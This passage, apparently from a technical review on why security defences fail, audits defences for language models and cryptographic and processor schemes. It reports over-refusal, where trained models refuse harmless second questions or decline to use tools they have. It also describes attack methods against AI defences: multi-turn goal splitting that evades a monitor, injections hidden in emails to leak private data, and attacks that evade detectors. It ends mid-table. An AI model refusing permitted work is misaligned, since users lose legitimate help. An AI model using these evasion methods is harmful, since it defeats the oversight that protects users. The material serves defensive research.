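*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) presented semantic smoothing as a defence against various types of jailbreak. The auditors object that a fluent attack is harmful because of its meaning, so a faithful paraphrase preserves the attack. As they predicted, the attack success rate rose by 8 points on Phi-4 and 6.5 on Granite, though neither rise is distinguishable from chance. The objection can't apply to every attack that lacks a nonsense suffix, because rewording almost eliminated one kind of disguised request in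 tests by Zhang, Guan and colleagues. A paraphrase may stop an attack that depends on particular wording, even if it preserves the meaning.

For defences that vote, the auditors recommend calculating, before any experiment, whether a unanimous vote could establish that a majority of all possible copies would agree. If all $N$ copies agree, the lower end of the usual 95% confidence interval for the true rate of agreement is $0.025^{1/N}$. With five copies that is 0.48, which is below 0.5, so at least six are needed. The seven copies used here give 0.59, which is enough.

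### A monitor with a borrowed rule

The sequential monitor was tested against a different attack, which splits a harmful goal into harmless-looking questions over four turns. Of 6,000 conversations, 2,526 ended in a jailbreak, and the monitor flagged only 306 of those, or 12%. It flagged 15% of the conversations that did not end in a jailbreak. The monitor's designers had reported a 93% success rate on their own benchmark.

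Pratap and colleagues conclude that the scores of attack conversations don't drift upwards, but the rule that requires this drift is one they supplied themselves. The published monitor judges the whole conversation up to the current turn. Their version scores each turn separately and adds up the scores, and splitting a goal into innocent questions keeps each turn harmless. A monitor that reads all four questions together might detect the goal. The low detection rate is therefore good evidence against adding up separate scores, but much weaker evidence against the published monitor.

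A list of keywords scored half of the conversations and a language model scored the other half, and the published figures combine the two. A keyword list misses any request that avoids its words, which is a fault in the algorithm regardless of what the conversation as a whole reveals. Pratap and colleagues say the most important next step is to separate the results for the two scorers. They could also report the average score per turn for attacks and for innocent conversations, since the behavioural assumption is about these averages.

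The 15% figure counts every alarm in a conversation that didn't end in a jailbreak as false, even if the conversation was a failed attack and the alarm was correct. The experiment also can't show whether the monitor prevented any jailbreaks, because nobody ran the same attacks without it.

The multi-turn results show that a model's refusals may not carry over from one kind of attack to another. DeepSeek refused every single-turn prompt but gave in during 76% of the conversations. Among the other three resistant models, Qwen gave in during 35%, Gemma during 21% and OLMo during 5%.

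### What a trained defence has learned

Some defences are models trained on examples of attacks, so they have no explicit rule to audit. An auditor can find out what such a model learned by changing one feature of a prompt at a time and observing how the model's output changes.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, measured the behavioural assumption directly with harmless prompts, so that every refusal was a mistake. They tested two training methods on small versions of Llama 3 and Mistral. StruQ marks instructions and data as separate fields and trains the model to follow only the instruction field. SecAlign uses pairs of answers to train the model to prefer the one that ignores an injected instruction. They suspected that models could learn a shortcut from the training data. If nearly all injected instructions come late in the prompt,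 a model can score well in training by treating whatever comes late as an attack.

The behavioural assumption was tested by putting two unrelated questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, in one prompt. The table shows how often each model refused these prompts.

| Model | Training | First question refused | Second question refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | None | 0.5% | 4.0% |
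| Llama 3 | StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 | SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral | None | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral | StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral | SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

This is a large effect, and the untrained models rule out the explanation that second questions are harder to answer. The models may have learned the shortcut because a second question looks a lot like an injection, since both are extra instructions that arrive after the first. But that doesn't help a user who asks two questions and gets only one answer.

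Li and colleagues also suspected that single words common in attacks, such as "override", trigger refusals. They report increases of 40 to 50 points, but for two external guards, ProtectAI and Lakera Guard, not for the trained models. SecAlign's version of Mistral refused none of the 113 harmless prompts containing such words, and on Llama 3 the two methods raised refusals by 5 and 9 points. The 40-to-50-point figures also compare different sets of prompts. A better test is to remove the trigger words from the same prompts. This reduced ProtectAI's refusals from 54% to 24%, so the words caused more than half of them. Lakera Guard's refusals fell only from 59% to 48%, so most of them had some other cause.

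The evidence for a third shortcut, based on topic, is weak. Li and colleagues found that trained models answered fewer exam questions correctly and attributed this to subjects missing from the training data, but they had no comparison group of familiar subjects. Five of the six average scores they give for this test also match, to within rounding, the averages from the prompts with two questions. The loss of accuracy therefore seems to be largely the position effect counted again.

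The position results indicate that the training method is at fault. They show that these models learned to distinguish early instructions from late ones, not that malicious and legitimate instructions are indistinguishable. Li and colleagues suggest adding harmless examples that resemble attacks to the training data. If the position effect then disappeared, that would confirm the diagnosis, but they haven't tried it.

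### Agents that fail before reading anything

At each step, an agent chooses a tool and then reads what the tool returns. A prompt injection can reach the agent only through what the tools return, so there is nothing to defend against when the agent makes its first choice, having seen only its instructions and the user's task. Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, used this first step to separate the effects of training from reactions to suspicious text. They gave models 97 harmless office tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark and recorded the first step on each task.

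| Model | Training | Valid first step | Refused | Malformed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | None | 97% | 1% | 2% | 87% |
| Llama 3 | StruQ | 23% | 8% | 69% | 80% |
| Llama 3 | SecAlign | 53% | 47% | 0% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 | Meta SecAlign | 95% | 0% | 5% | 86% |
| Mistral | None | 98% | 0% | 2% | 51% |
| Mistral | StruQ | 24% | 5% | 71% | 14% |
| Mistral | SecAlign | 54% | 46% | 0% | 1% |

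The clearest finding is that SecAlign training made one model reluctant to use tools at all. When asked to find a report in a folder, the model replied that it couldn't access files, although its instructions listed the tools for doing so. It had not yet received any outside text, so it wasn't refusing because of an attack or anything in the data that looked like one.

The malformed outputs are harder to interpret. StruQ's version of Llama 3 failed the first step on 77% of tasks but completed 80% of them, so it must have recovered from a bad first step on more than half of all tasks. It also needed only slightly more steps than the untrained model. Some of those failures may therefore have been formatting errors with little effect. StruQ trains models to use special tags, which the test software might have misread. Li and Zhao say they stripped out the tags and inspected the remaining errors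 by hand, and that most were genuine. Even so, a high rate of malformed first steps does not reliably show whether an agent can do its job.

The completion rates don't isolate the effect of the training, because Li and Zhao also inserted attack-like phrases into about 30% of the tool outputs. An agent that failed after the first step may have been reacting to those phrases. Only the first step is unaffected by them.

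They also report that training made models worse at refusing attacks. On a set of 289 attacks, refusals fell from 83% for the original Llama 3 to 27% after SecAlign. But they had picked 160 of those attacks because an untrained model refused them and a trained one didn't, so a fall was bound to appear. The result shows that such attacks exist, but not whether training makes a model less secure overall.

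Meta SecAlign, a version of the method released by Meta, lost almost no performance. It made a valid first step on 95% of tasks and completed 86%. Like SecAlign, it relies on the assumption that training can teach a model to ignore instructions in data. By the test of what a rival algorithm would also need, the damage to the other agents is a fault in how their designers carried out the training, because the shared assumption doesn't require it. The comparison is imperfect because Meta SecAlign starts from a slightly newer model than the one Li and Zhao compare it with.

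Google DeepMind's experience with a much larger model supports the same diagnosis. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* reports that training on attacks made Gemini harder to attack without noticeably harming its other abilities, contrary to the common view that such training always makes a model worse. It also warns against mistaking a model's inability to follow instructions for security. Mistral with SecAlign completed 1% of its tasks. An agent that limited will probably fail at an attacker's tasks too, so a designer who measured only attack success could mistake its incompetence for a strong defence.

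Meta SecAlign's better training removed the damage to the agent's ordinary work, but Nasr and colleagues still broke the defence, along with eleven others. It remains unclear whether training on known attacks can ever stop new ones.

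## Cases from cryptography and processor security

Cryptographers usually write down the assumption behind a defence before anyone attacks it, and often prove that the defence works if the assumption is true. An auditor then doesn't have to reconstruct the assumption from the designers' explanations, as Pratap and colleagues had to for some jailbreak defences. If the defence breaks, the proof helps locate the fault.

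### How a proof narrows the blame

Suppose a designer builds an encryption scheme from AES, the most widely used block cipher. A block cipher uses a secret key to scramble blocks of a fixed length, which is 128 bits for AES. Nobody has proved that AES is secure, so the designer assumes that an attacker without the key can't distinguish AES from a random permutation, which is a randomly chosen shuffling of all possible blocks.

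The designer then shows how to turn any attacker $A$ who breaks the scheme into an attacker $B$ who distinguishes AES from a random permutation at similar cost. Cryptographers call this a reduction. It gives an inequality of the form

$$\mathrm{Adv}_{\text{scheme}}(A) \;\le\; \mathrm{Adv}_{\text{AES}}(B) + \delta.$$

$\mathrm{Adv}$ is the attacker's advantage, from 0 for someone who can only guess to 1 for someone who always succeeds. The small term $\delta$ allows for luck. If $A$ nearly always succeeds and $\delta$ is tiny, $B$ must nearly always succeed too, which means it breaks a cipher that experts have attacked for decades without success.

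If the code is correct, a practical break has three possible explanations. The assumption about AES may be false. The proof may contain an error, so that the inequality doesn't hold. Or the attacker may have done something outside the model of attackers and devices that every proof relies on. A typical model lets attackers request encryptions of messages they choose, but not measure how much power the device uses.

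An error in a security proof doesn't always mean the algorithm is at fault. In 2012, cryptographers found a mistake in the security proof of GCM, another popular way of encrypting with AES. They repaired the proof, with a somewhat weaker guarantee, and left GCM unchanged. To show that the algorithm is at fault, someone has to find an attack that exploits the error.

### OCB2: a rule that the receiver could break

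OCB is a family of three schemes for authenticated encryption, which hides a message and lets the receiver detect tampering. The sender attaches a short tag, and the receiver rejects any message whose tag doesn't match. A forgery is a message that the attacker made and the receiver accepts. Phillip Rogaway published OCB2 with a security proof in 2004, and the international standards body ISO adopted it in 2009.

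In late 2018, Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu of the Japanese company NEC published a forgery attack that always succeeds. It needs one genuine encrypted message, one message sent to the receiver, and a few simple bit operations. According to the proof, an attack this small had less than a one in $10^{36}$ chance of success.

The forgery works with any block cipher, so the fault isn't in AES. It would succeed even if a truly random permutation replaced AES, which would make the assumption perfectly true. The attacker also uses only powers that the model allows. The forgery follows from the specification, so it doesn't depend on a coding error. That leaves the proof, and Minematsu (2018), in *An Analysis of Parallelizable Authenticated Encryption*, located the error in the argument that joins its separate steps.

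OCB2 disguises each block with a secret mask $\Delta$. The mask depends on the block's position and on a nonce, a number that the sender uses for only one message under each key. Write $E$ for the block cipher and $\oplus$ for the operation that compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ. Applying the same mask twice cancels it out. OCB2 encrypts every block except the last with a procedure called XEX, and handles the last with one called XE:

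$$\mathrm{XEX}(X) = E(\Delta \oplus X) \oplus \Delta, \qquad \mathrm{XE}(X) = E(\Delta \oplus X).$$

Each procedure is safe by itself. But if both process the same $X$ with the same mask, anyone who sees the two results can combine them to get the mask:

$$\mathrm{XEX}(X) \oplus \mathrm{XE}(X) = \Delta.$$

Rogaway knew this, and his proof that the masked cipher is secure required that no position in a message ever use both procedures under the same nonce. He also proved that OCB2 would be secure if it ran on an ideal masked cipher. Both proofs are correct, but he wrongly assumed that OCB2 always meets the requirement of the first.

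The sender obeys the rule against using both XE and XEX at the same position under the same nonce, because each message has a new nonce and each position in it is either last or not. But the receiver has to process whatever arrives. If the sender encrypted a two-block message, position 1 used XEX. When an attacker sends a one-block message with the same nonce, the receiver treats position 1 as the last and uses XE there. Maram, Masny and colleagues point out that OCB2 still hides messages from an attacker who can only request encryptions, because the rule is broken only during decryption.

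Inoue and Minematsu had been rereading OCB2's security proof for educational purposes. They believed the scheme was secure and first tried to repair the gap in the proof. Within three weeks of their announcement, other researchers had extended the attack to decrypting messages. A second proof, published in 2013, was also meant to cover OCB2, and the forgery refutes it too.

If OCB2 also uses XEX for the last block, which takes one extra $\oplus$, it has the guarantee that Rogaway originally claimed. This repair leaves the assumption about the block cipher unchanged, so the fault was in the algorithm. But the repaired version can't communicate with existing OCB2 devices, and the standards committee chose to drop the scheme instead. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27 (2019) announced a major weakness in January 2019, and ISO/IEC (2020) removed OCB2 from the next edition of the standard.

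The attack doesn't work on OCB1 or OCB3, the other two members of the family, because they keep the masks for a last block handled by XE separate from those for XEX. But Liénardy and Lafitte report in *A weakness in OCB3 used with short nonces* (2024) that OCB3 can lose both secrecy and protection against forgery if the nonces are short, and that the damage lasts until the users change the key. They trace this to an implicit condition in the proof. Liénardy (2023) also found easy forgeries against XOCB, a newer relative, and traced them to its message padding. XOCB's proof also had a matching flaw, and a feature borrowed from OCB3 suggested a simple repair.

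### HMAC with MD5: a false assumption and a surviving scheme

With HMAC, the assumption failed and the scheme survived. HMAC computes an authentication tag from a hash function, which turns a message of any length into a short digest. For the hash function MD5, the digest has 128 bits. HMAC applies the hash $H$ twice, each time with a secret value derived from the key $K$:

$$\mathrm{HMAC}_K(M) = H\big(K_2 \,\|\, H(K_1 \,\|\, M)\big),$$

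where $\|$ joins two strings. A collision is a pair of different messages with the same digest. If an attacker could find a collision in the inner hash, the two messages would have the same tag. The attacker could then obtain the tag for one and attach it to the other.

The original proof of 1996 therefore assumed that attackers can't find such collisions. MD5 processes a message in blocks, using a compression function that updates an internal state after each one. The proof had two assumptions:

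1. With a secret key, the compression function's output looks random to anyone without the key.
2. An attacker who doesn't know the starting state, but can ask for the digests of chosen messages, can't find a collision.

The second assumption is weak collision resistance. Bellare explains in *New Proofs for NMAC and HMAC* (2006) that new attacks on the hash functions MD5 and SHA-1 showed the assumption was false for both.

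HMAC's original security proof relied on two assumptions, and collision attacks showed that one of them was false for MD5. The proof therefore no longer supported HMAC with MD5, but the attacks didn't produce a forgery. When an assumption fails, a proof of this kind doesn't establish whether the scheme is secure, and it may still be secure for another reason.

The reason is that an attacker has more to work with under the weak collision resistance assumption than when attacking HMAC. The collision search for MD5 must start from a known internal state. Under the assumption, the attacker can get one by requesting a digest, because the digest is the internal state after the last block. HMAC's outer hash hides that state. An attacker can still collect tags and wait for two inner digests to match by chance, but with 128-bit digests this takes about $2^{64}$ messages, or 18 billion billion. As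 late as 2014, cryptographers knew of no better attack on HMAC with the full MD5.

Bellare then proved HMAC secure from the first assumption alone. The original proof had relied on more than HMAC's security required. Only the proof needed repair, so nobody had to change any software.

Under the new guarantee, an attacker's advantage against HMAC can still be up to about $\ell q$ times the advantage against the compression function, for $q$ messages of up to $\ell$ blocks each. With $2^{30}$ messages of $2^{10}$ blocks, an advantage of $2^{-60}$ could grow to $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million. Later research showed that no general proof can give a much tighter bound.

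Collisions are also a warning about the first assumption, because they reveal structure in a function that is supposed to look random. Other researchers adapted collision techniques to attack HMAC with MD4, the predecessor of MD5. In 2011, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards, advised that removing HMAC with MD5 from existing protocols might not be urgent, but that new protocols shouldn't use it. That seems reasonable for a scheme that has lost some of its safety margin but hasn't been broken.

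### WPA2: two proofs and a missing connection

The WPA2 protocol encrypts Wi-Fi traffic. When a phone joins a network, the phone and the access point exchange four messages, called the four-way handshake. Each device contributes a random number, and both derive a session key from the two numbers and a shared secret, such as one based on the Wi-Fi password. After the third message, the phone installs the key, sets a packet counter to zero and sends the fourth message. The counter provides a fresh nonce for each packet the phone encrypts.

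If the fourth message of the WPA2 handshake gets lost, the access point sends the third again. The phone then reinstalls the same key and resets its nonce counter to zero, so it encrypts new packets with nonces it has already used. An attacker within radio range can cause this by blocking the fourth message. Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens discovered this key reinstallation attack and named it KRACK.

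WPA2 encrypts a packet $M$ by combining it with a stream of bits $S$ that depends on the key and the nonce. If two packets share a nonce, they share $S$, and

$$(M_1 \oplus S) \oplus (M_2 \oplus S) = M_1 \oplus M_2.$$

An attacker who can guess the contents of one packet can therefore read the other without learning the key.

The attack on WPA2 was surprising because, as Vanhoef (2017) notes in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, researchers had proved that the key negotiated in the handshake stays secret and, separately, that the encryption protocol is secure. The discoverers say their attack contradicts none of the properties proved for the handshake. The key stays secret and nobody can impersonate the phone or the access point, but the proofs didn't model when a device installs the key.

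The attack doesn't recover the password or the session key. On Linux and Android 6.0, the second installation used an all-zero key, so the attacker knew the key in use. The device had stopped using the negotiated key, but that key was still secret, so even this case doesn't contradict the theorem.

In *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020) built a model that includes key installation, repeated messages, packet counters and a power-saving mode. They also dropped the usual assumption of perfect encryption and let the attacker exploit a repeated nonce. When the model omitted the countermeasures, their automated prover found the key reinstallation attacks. Adding what the earlier models had left out was therefore enough to reveal the problem. Cremers and colleagues describe the 2005 analysis as proof sketches of the handshake's core components, so it was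 not a proof about WPA2 as a whole.

The encryption protocol's proof assumes that no nonce repeats under the same key. This is an assumption about how devices behave, and the handshake made it false. Cryptography Engineering's *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) blames the failure on people having studied the handshake and the encryption protocol separately, without looking closely at how they fit together.

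The fault was in the algorithm, since the Wi-Fi standard required devices to accept a repeated third message. A comparison between devices confirms this. Windows and Apple's iOS ignored repeated third messages, contrary to the standard, and so escaped the main attack, though not every variant. Devices that followed the standard more closely were vulnerable to the main attack.

Repairing the protocol took several attempts. Vanhoef and Piessens had argued only informally that their first countermeasure would work, and the standard adopted a slightly different one. In 2018, they bypassed the official countermeasure in *Release the Kraken*. Some of the new attacks used the power-saving mode, which can also install keys, though it looks irrelevant to security. They proposed further changes, and Cremers and colleagues proved that, in their model, some of these are enough to keep the keys secret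 and authenticate the handshake.

That proof also covers only what its model includes. In 2021, Vanhoef published another set of attacks, some of which exploit the standard's rules for splitting and combining packets. A proof about keys and nonces doesn't cover those rules. A proof about the standard also doesn't show that a manufacturer's code follows it.

### GoFetch: a processor that treats data as addresses

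Some attacks get a secret from the physical behaviour of a computer instead of from its output. A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. Another program on the same machine can time its own memory accesses to work out which parts of the cache have changed. If an encryption program looks up a table entry whose position depends on the key, the other program can learn something about the key from those changes.

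Programmers prevent this with constant-time code, in which secrets never affect which instructions run, which memory addresses they use or how long they take. For example, a program can read every entry in the table and use arithmetic to keep the right one. *GoFetch* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls the ban on secret-dependent addresses the cornerstone defence against such attacks, but reports extracting secret keys from programs that followed it.

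The ban on using secret values as addresses rests on the behavioural assumption that the processor uses a value as an address only when the program does. This is false on Apple's M-series chips, which contain a data memory-dependent prefetcher, a circuit that tries to load data before a program requests it. The prefetcher examines values as they arrive in the cache, and if one looks like an address, it loads whatever is stored there. A secret number can therefore leave a trace in the cache even if the program only did arithmetic with it.

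The attacker chooses inputs to the encryption program so that an intermediate value looks like an address only if a guess about part of the key is correct. The attacker can then tell from the prefetcher's effect on the cache whether the guess was right.

Researchers had found this prefetcher in 2022, but believed that it activated only when a program worked through a list of addresses. Encryption programs rarely do that, so they seemed safe. Chen and colleagues found that it activates for any program and on any cached value that resembles an address. The first study had identified the false assumption but underestimated how often it fails.

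Chen and colleagues recovered keys from four programs. Two use the older methods RSA and Diffie–Hellman, and two use Kyber and Dilithium, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers. All four programs ran on the same kind of processor, which suggests a shared cause, although four separate coding errors could also explain the result. According to the *GoFetch* website, a setting on Apple's M3 chip disables the prefetcher, so an engineer can test the cause more directly by running the same code on the same chip with the prefetcher on and off. This changes only the prefetcher's behaviour.

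Apple can't remove the prefetcher from chips it has already sold, and the setting doesn't disable it on the M1 or M2. Programmers can instead run encryption on the chip's slower cores, where the prefetcher isn't active, or combine secret values with random numbers so that an attacker can't control the resulting values. Every affected library needs these changes, even though its code followed the old rule.

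Intel, like Apple, uses this type of prefetcher. In follow-up work from December 2024, the GoFetch researchers worked out how Intel's behaves and showed that it can leak information even when it follows an invalid address.

### Leakage contracts

The rule for constant-time code tells programmers what to avoid, but for a long time no equally precise rule told processor designers what their chips could reveal. A leakage contract supplies one. For a program $p$ and starting memory contents $\sigma$, the contract gives a list $C(p,\sigma)$ of everything the processor may reveal. In the contract behind constant-time code, the list contains the instructions that run and the addresses they use. Let $H(p,\sigma)$ be what an attacker can actually measure, such as the state of the cache afterwards. The processor satisfies the contract if, for every program and every two starting memories,

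$$C(p,\sigma) = C(p,\sigma') \;\Longrightarrow\; H(p,\sigma) = H(p,\sigma').$$

In words, if the contract gives the same list for two runs, the attacker must not be able to tell them apart. The programmer must separately ensure that $C(p,\sigma) = C(p,\sigma')$ whenever $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ differ only in their secrets. If the processor designer meets the first requirement and the programmer meets the second, the attacker's measurements do not depend on the secret. If a secret leaks through a channel that $H$ covers, at least one of these requirements has not been met.

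An engineer can check the two duties separately, because checking the program requires only the contract and checking the processor doesn't require any particular program. In an invented example, a program only reads the number stored at address 100. The table compares two runs.

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Number stored at address 100 | 7 | 5000 |
| Addresses the contract lists | 100 | 100 |
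| Addresses cached by an ordinary processor | 100 | 100 |
| Addresses cached if a prefetcher treats 5000 as an address | 100 | 100 and 5000 |

The contract's lists are the same, so an ordinary processor passes this test. The processor with the prefetcher fails it, even without running an encryption program.

Revizor, a testing tool that researchers at Microsoft and several universities introduced in 2022, automates such comparisons on commercial processors. It works in four steps:

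1. Generate a short random program and many random inputs.
2. Run the program in a simulator to find out what the contract allows each input to reveal.
3. Run it on the real processor and measure the cache after each input.
4. Report a violation if two inputs have the same contract list but leave different traces in the cache.

Revizor detected known weaknesses such as Spectre, in which a processor leaks data when it runs instructions before confirming they are needed. These detections are positive controls. Revizor also found variants that nobody had reported.

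In 2025, researchers from Microsoft and ETH Zurich extended the method to the barriers between programs, the operating system and virtual machines. They tested six processors from Intel and AMD and found four new leaks, with only two false alarms. AMD disclosed the new leaks in its processors that July and issued updates. The researchers found the leaks by testing a general claim about the processor, so nobody had to find a vulnerable program first.

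Testing of this kind can refute a contract but can't prove that a processor satisfies it, because no tool can try every program. Random inputs may also miss a rare trigger. For example, a prefetcher might react only to values whose first 32 bits match those of a valid address. A random value would trigger it about once in 4.3 billion tries, so the tester would have to deliberately include values that look like addresses. A tool that monitors only the cache also can't detect a leak through power consumption.

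A manufacturer could also respond to a violation by changing the contract. If a new version allowed the processor to reveal any cached value that resembles an address, Apple's prefetcher would comply, but much existing constant-time code would violate the contract because it keeps secret values in memory. The fault would formally move from the processor to the code, although neither had changed. The new contract would be more accurate, but programmers would have to protect every secret value that might look like an address.

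## Repairing, narrowing or abandoning a defence

Once an engineer knows which part of a defence failed, she can choose a response to match.

| What failed | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The code | Fix the code and repeat the attack | The invented filter that read only the first thousand characters |
| The algorithm | Replace the algorithm and keep the assumption | OCB2, which one extra operation would have repaired |
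| The threat model, because it includes attackers the defence can't stop | Narrow the threat model and tell users | Control-flow integrity, which doesn't stop attacks that only change data |
| The assumption, though a weaker one would be enough | Weaken the assumption and redo the proof or the tests | HMAC with MD5, which doesn't need collision resistance |
| The assumption, in every form the defence could use | Stop relying on it | Known-answer detection |

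If the fault was in the test, she needs a better test before she changes anything else.

Narrowing the threat model is the response that takes the least work and is easiest to abuse. The perplexity filter's stated limit, that it doesn't work on prompts written by people, is an honest narrowing because a customer can judge whether she has to worry about such prompts. A vendor who excludes "attacks that evade the filter" is left with a claim that is true of any filter. Narrowing also doesn't fix the defence, so customers who installed it under the old claim still need a different one.

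Blaming the algorithm when the assumption behind it is false leads to repeated patching. Each new version seems to work, and users trust it, until somebody adapts an attack to it and it fails for the same reason. The opposite mistake, discarding a sound idea after one poor version, is harder to notice because no later attack will expose it. For example, thermometer encoding weakened adversarial training when the two were combined, so a team that had tested only the combination might have given up on adversarial training.

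### Honeypots for image classifiers

In security, a honeypot is a decoy that attracts attackers so that defenders can catch them. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to adversarial examples in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*. They added a faint pattern of small squares to some training images and gave them all the same label, so the classifier learned to assign that label to any image with the pattern. This learned association, called a trapdoor, is meant to be easier to exploit than any natural weakness in the classifier, so an attacker who follows the gradient should find it.

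The defender records a signature $S$, which is the network's average internal activation on images with the pattern. If $g(x)$ is the activation for a new image $x$, the detector rejects the image when

$$\frac{g(x)\cdot S}{\|g(x)\|\,\|S\|} > \phi,$$

where $\phi$ is a threshold. The left side is 1 when the two activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

The behavioural assumption is that attackers' searches end in a trapdoor. With a trapdoor for every label, the detector caught at least 94% of the images made by each of six standard attacks, with false alarms on 5% of natural images. Shan and colleagues also proved that an altered image whose activation resembles a trapdoor's will probably fool the classifier. A defender needs the converse, that every image fooling the classifier has such an activation, which they acknowledge they haven't proved.

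Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, broke the baseline version of the defence in two and a half hours, including the time spent reading the code. He measured the detector by its AUC, the chance that it rates a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random natural one, which is 0.5 for guessing. His first attack combined fooling the classifier and evading the detector into one weighted score, and reduced the AUC to 0.46. Shan and colleagues had tried the same formula without success, and Carlini couldn't explain why their results differed.

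An attack that optimises a weighted score for misclassification and avoiding detection can waste its permitted changes on a goal it has already met. Carlini's improved attack works on whichever goal is still unmet, and avoids steps towards misclassification that would make the image easier to detect. It reduced the detector's AUC to 0.02. Even with false alarms on 10% of natural images, the detector caught none of the adversarial ones.

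These images fooled the classifier without resembling the trapdoor, so even a perfect comparison with the signature would have missed them. The assumption is therefore false for attackers who know about the trapdoors, even if they don't know the signature. Carlini estimated the signature by running an ordinary attack on many images and averaging the activations, which works because ordinary attacks fall into the trapdoors.

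Shan and colleagues amended the defence in two ways before the final version of their paper appeared. They made the detector compare only a random 5% of the neurons, a selection the defender can change at any time, and they allowed each label to have several trapdoors. On MNIST, Carlini's attack with a known signature succeeded nearly 90% of the time against the baseline and about 40% against the version with random neurons. Extra trapdoors made little difference. Shan and colleagues called these results preliminary and asked for stronger attacks.

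Both amendments changed the algorithm but kept the behavioural assumption behind it. An image whose activation differs clearly from the signature across the whole layer will usually also differ on a random sample of neurons. Random sampling should therefore mostly catch images that only just evade the full comparison, and a more thorough attack should evade it.

A later test supports this. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) attacked the honeypot defence on CIFAR-10 with a method developed from Carlini's. Shan and colleagues had reported a 2% attack success rate. The new attack succeeded 100% of the time when the detector raised false alarms on 5% of natural images, and over 90% of the time when it raised them on half. Shan's team confirmed that the images evaded their detector. Bryniarski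 and colleagues include the random neurons in their description of the defence but don't mention using several trapdoors per label, so the second amendment may remain untested.

### Retraining Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* describes how Google DeepMind responded to prompt injection by retraining the model. The team generated thousands of injections that worked on Gemini 2.0, paired them with safe responses, and trained Gemini 2.5 on the pairs. In the tests, an attacker hides text in an email or a calendar event to try to make the assistant send the attacker a private detail, such as a passport number. The same text has to work across many conversations that the attacker can't see.

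The team first tried old injections on the new model, Gemini 2.5. On a set of 1,799 prompts, the attack success rate fell from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5. They then reran their automated searches against Gemini 2.5.

| Search method | Tool | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP, which branches out from readable injections and drops the weak ones | Email | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| | Calendar | 100% | 94.6% |
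| Actor-Critic, in which one model writes and another suggests improvements | Email | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| | Calendar | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search, which adds random tokens | Email | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| | Calendar | 98.6% | 0% |

The average over the six rows falls from 89% to 42%. But an attacker can choose the most effective method, which for the calendar still worked 94.6% of the time. The team says that without the new searches it would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness.

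Defenders have to repeat the search after each change because old injections are a biased sample. The search kept them because they worked on the old model, and almost any change to the model will spoil some of them, even if equally good replacements are easy to find. But a new search can also produce weaker injections than the old one. When the team earlier tested eight defences on Gemini 2.0 with three search methods, injections tuned to the defended model did worse than those tuned to the undefended one in eight of the 24 combinations. The team suspects that the defence gave the search a poor signal, much like an obfuscated gradient. A thorough test therefore includes both old and new attacks.

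Retraining almost eliminated attacks that add random tokens, even through the calendar tool, which the training data left out. It helped much less against attacks written in readable text. TAP's success rate fell by 46 points for email but only 5 for the calendar. The calendar's absence from the training data can't fully explain that gap, because Actor-Critic's rate fell further for the calendar than for email.

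Ending the prompt with a warning not to reveal private information cut TAP's success rate on the calendar from 94.6% to 6.2%. The same warning had held the rate to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, so most of the protection came from the warning, not the retraining. The warning could also stop the assistant from sharing a passport number with a travel agent when the user asks it to, and the team expects that it may do worse against attacks that need several steps.

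Google DeepMind in effect weakened its assumption. Training now only has to make successful injections rarer and more expensive, rather than make the model ignore every injection, while other layers of defence deal with the rest.

### Training on strategies instead of wordings

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) argues that earlier defences failed because they judged whether a text looked or behaved like a known injection, and attackers could change both. Its defence, RETA, trains the model to reason, before each action, about whether the action follows from the user's task, which the attacker can't edit.

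RETA's designers ran six adaptive attacks against it on two small models, with 40 vulnerable test cases per attack on each model. Every attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. The average success rates for the two models were 2.92% and 3.75%, or seven and nine successes in 240 attempts. These rates are much lower than Gemini's, but the models, tasks and attack budgets differ too much for a direct comparison. The samples are also small, so an attack that worked in three of the 40 cases could have a true success rate of about 20%.

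In a later paper, *PIPETTE*, the same team examined why retraining can fail (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They compared two automated attackers as sources of training data for one small model. During training, one attacker succeeded on 69% of its attempts and the other on 33%. Yet the model trained on the more successful attacker's injections was easier to break with the strongest of three unfamiliar attacks, which succeeded 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for the model trained on the other attacker's injections. Both attackers kept rewording a few strategies, such as claiming that the user's task was already complete, so a model trained on their injections may learn to resist only those strategies.

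Their method, PIPETTE, rewards the training attacker for strategies it hasn't used before. Adaptive attacks on the resulting models succeeded 0% to 10% of the time on AgentDojo. That supports their explanation, but no independent team has yet attacked RETA or PIPETTE in these studies, and the honeypot defence's designers also reported good figures for it.

### Enforcing limits outside the model

Another response is to stop relying on the model to recognise attacks and instead place ordinary software between the agent and its tools, where it checks every proposed action against a policy. If the policy forbids sending money to a new account, the software blocks the transfer even when the model fails to recognise the attack. Examples include CaMeL, which plans its actions before reading untrusted text, and Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of rules.

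*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares several out-of-band defences. All of them drop the assumption that the model can separate instructions from data, but they need other assumptions in its place.

| New assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
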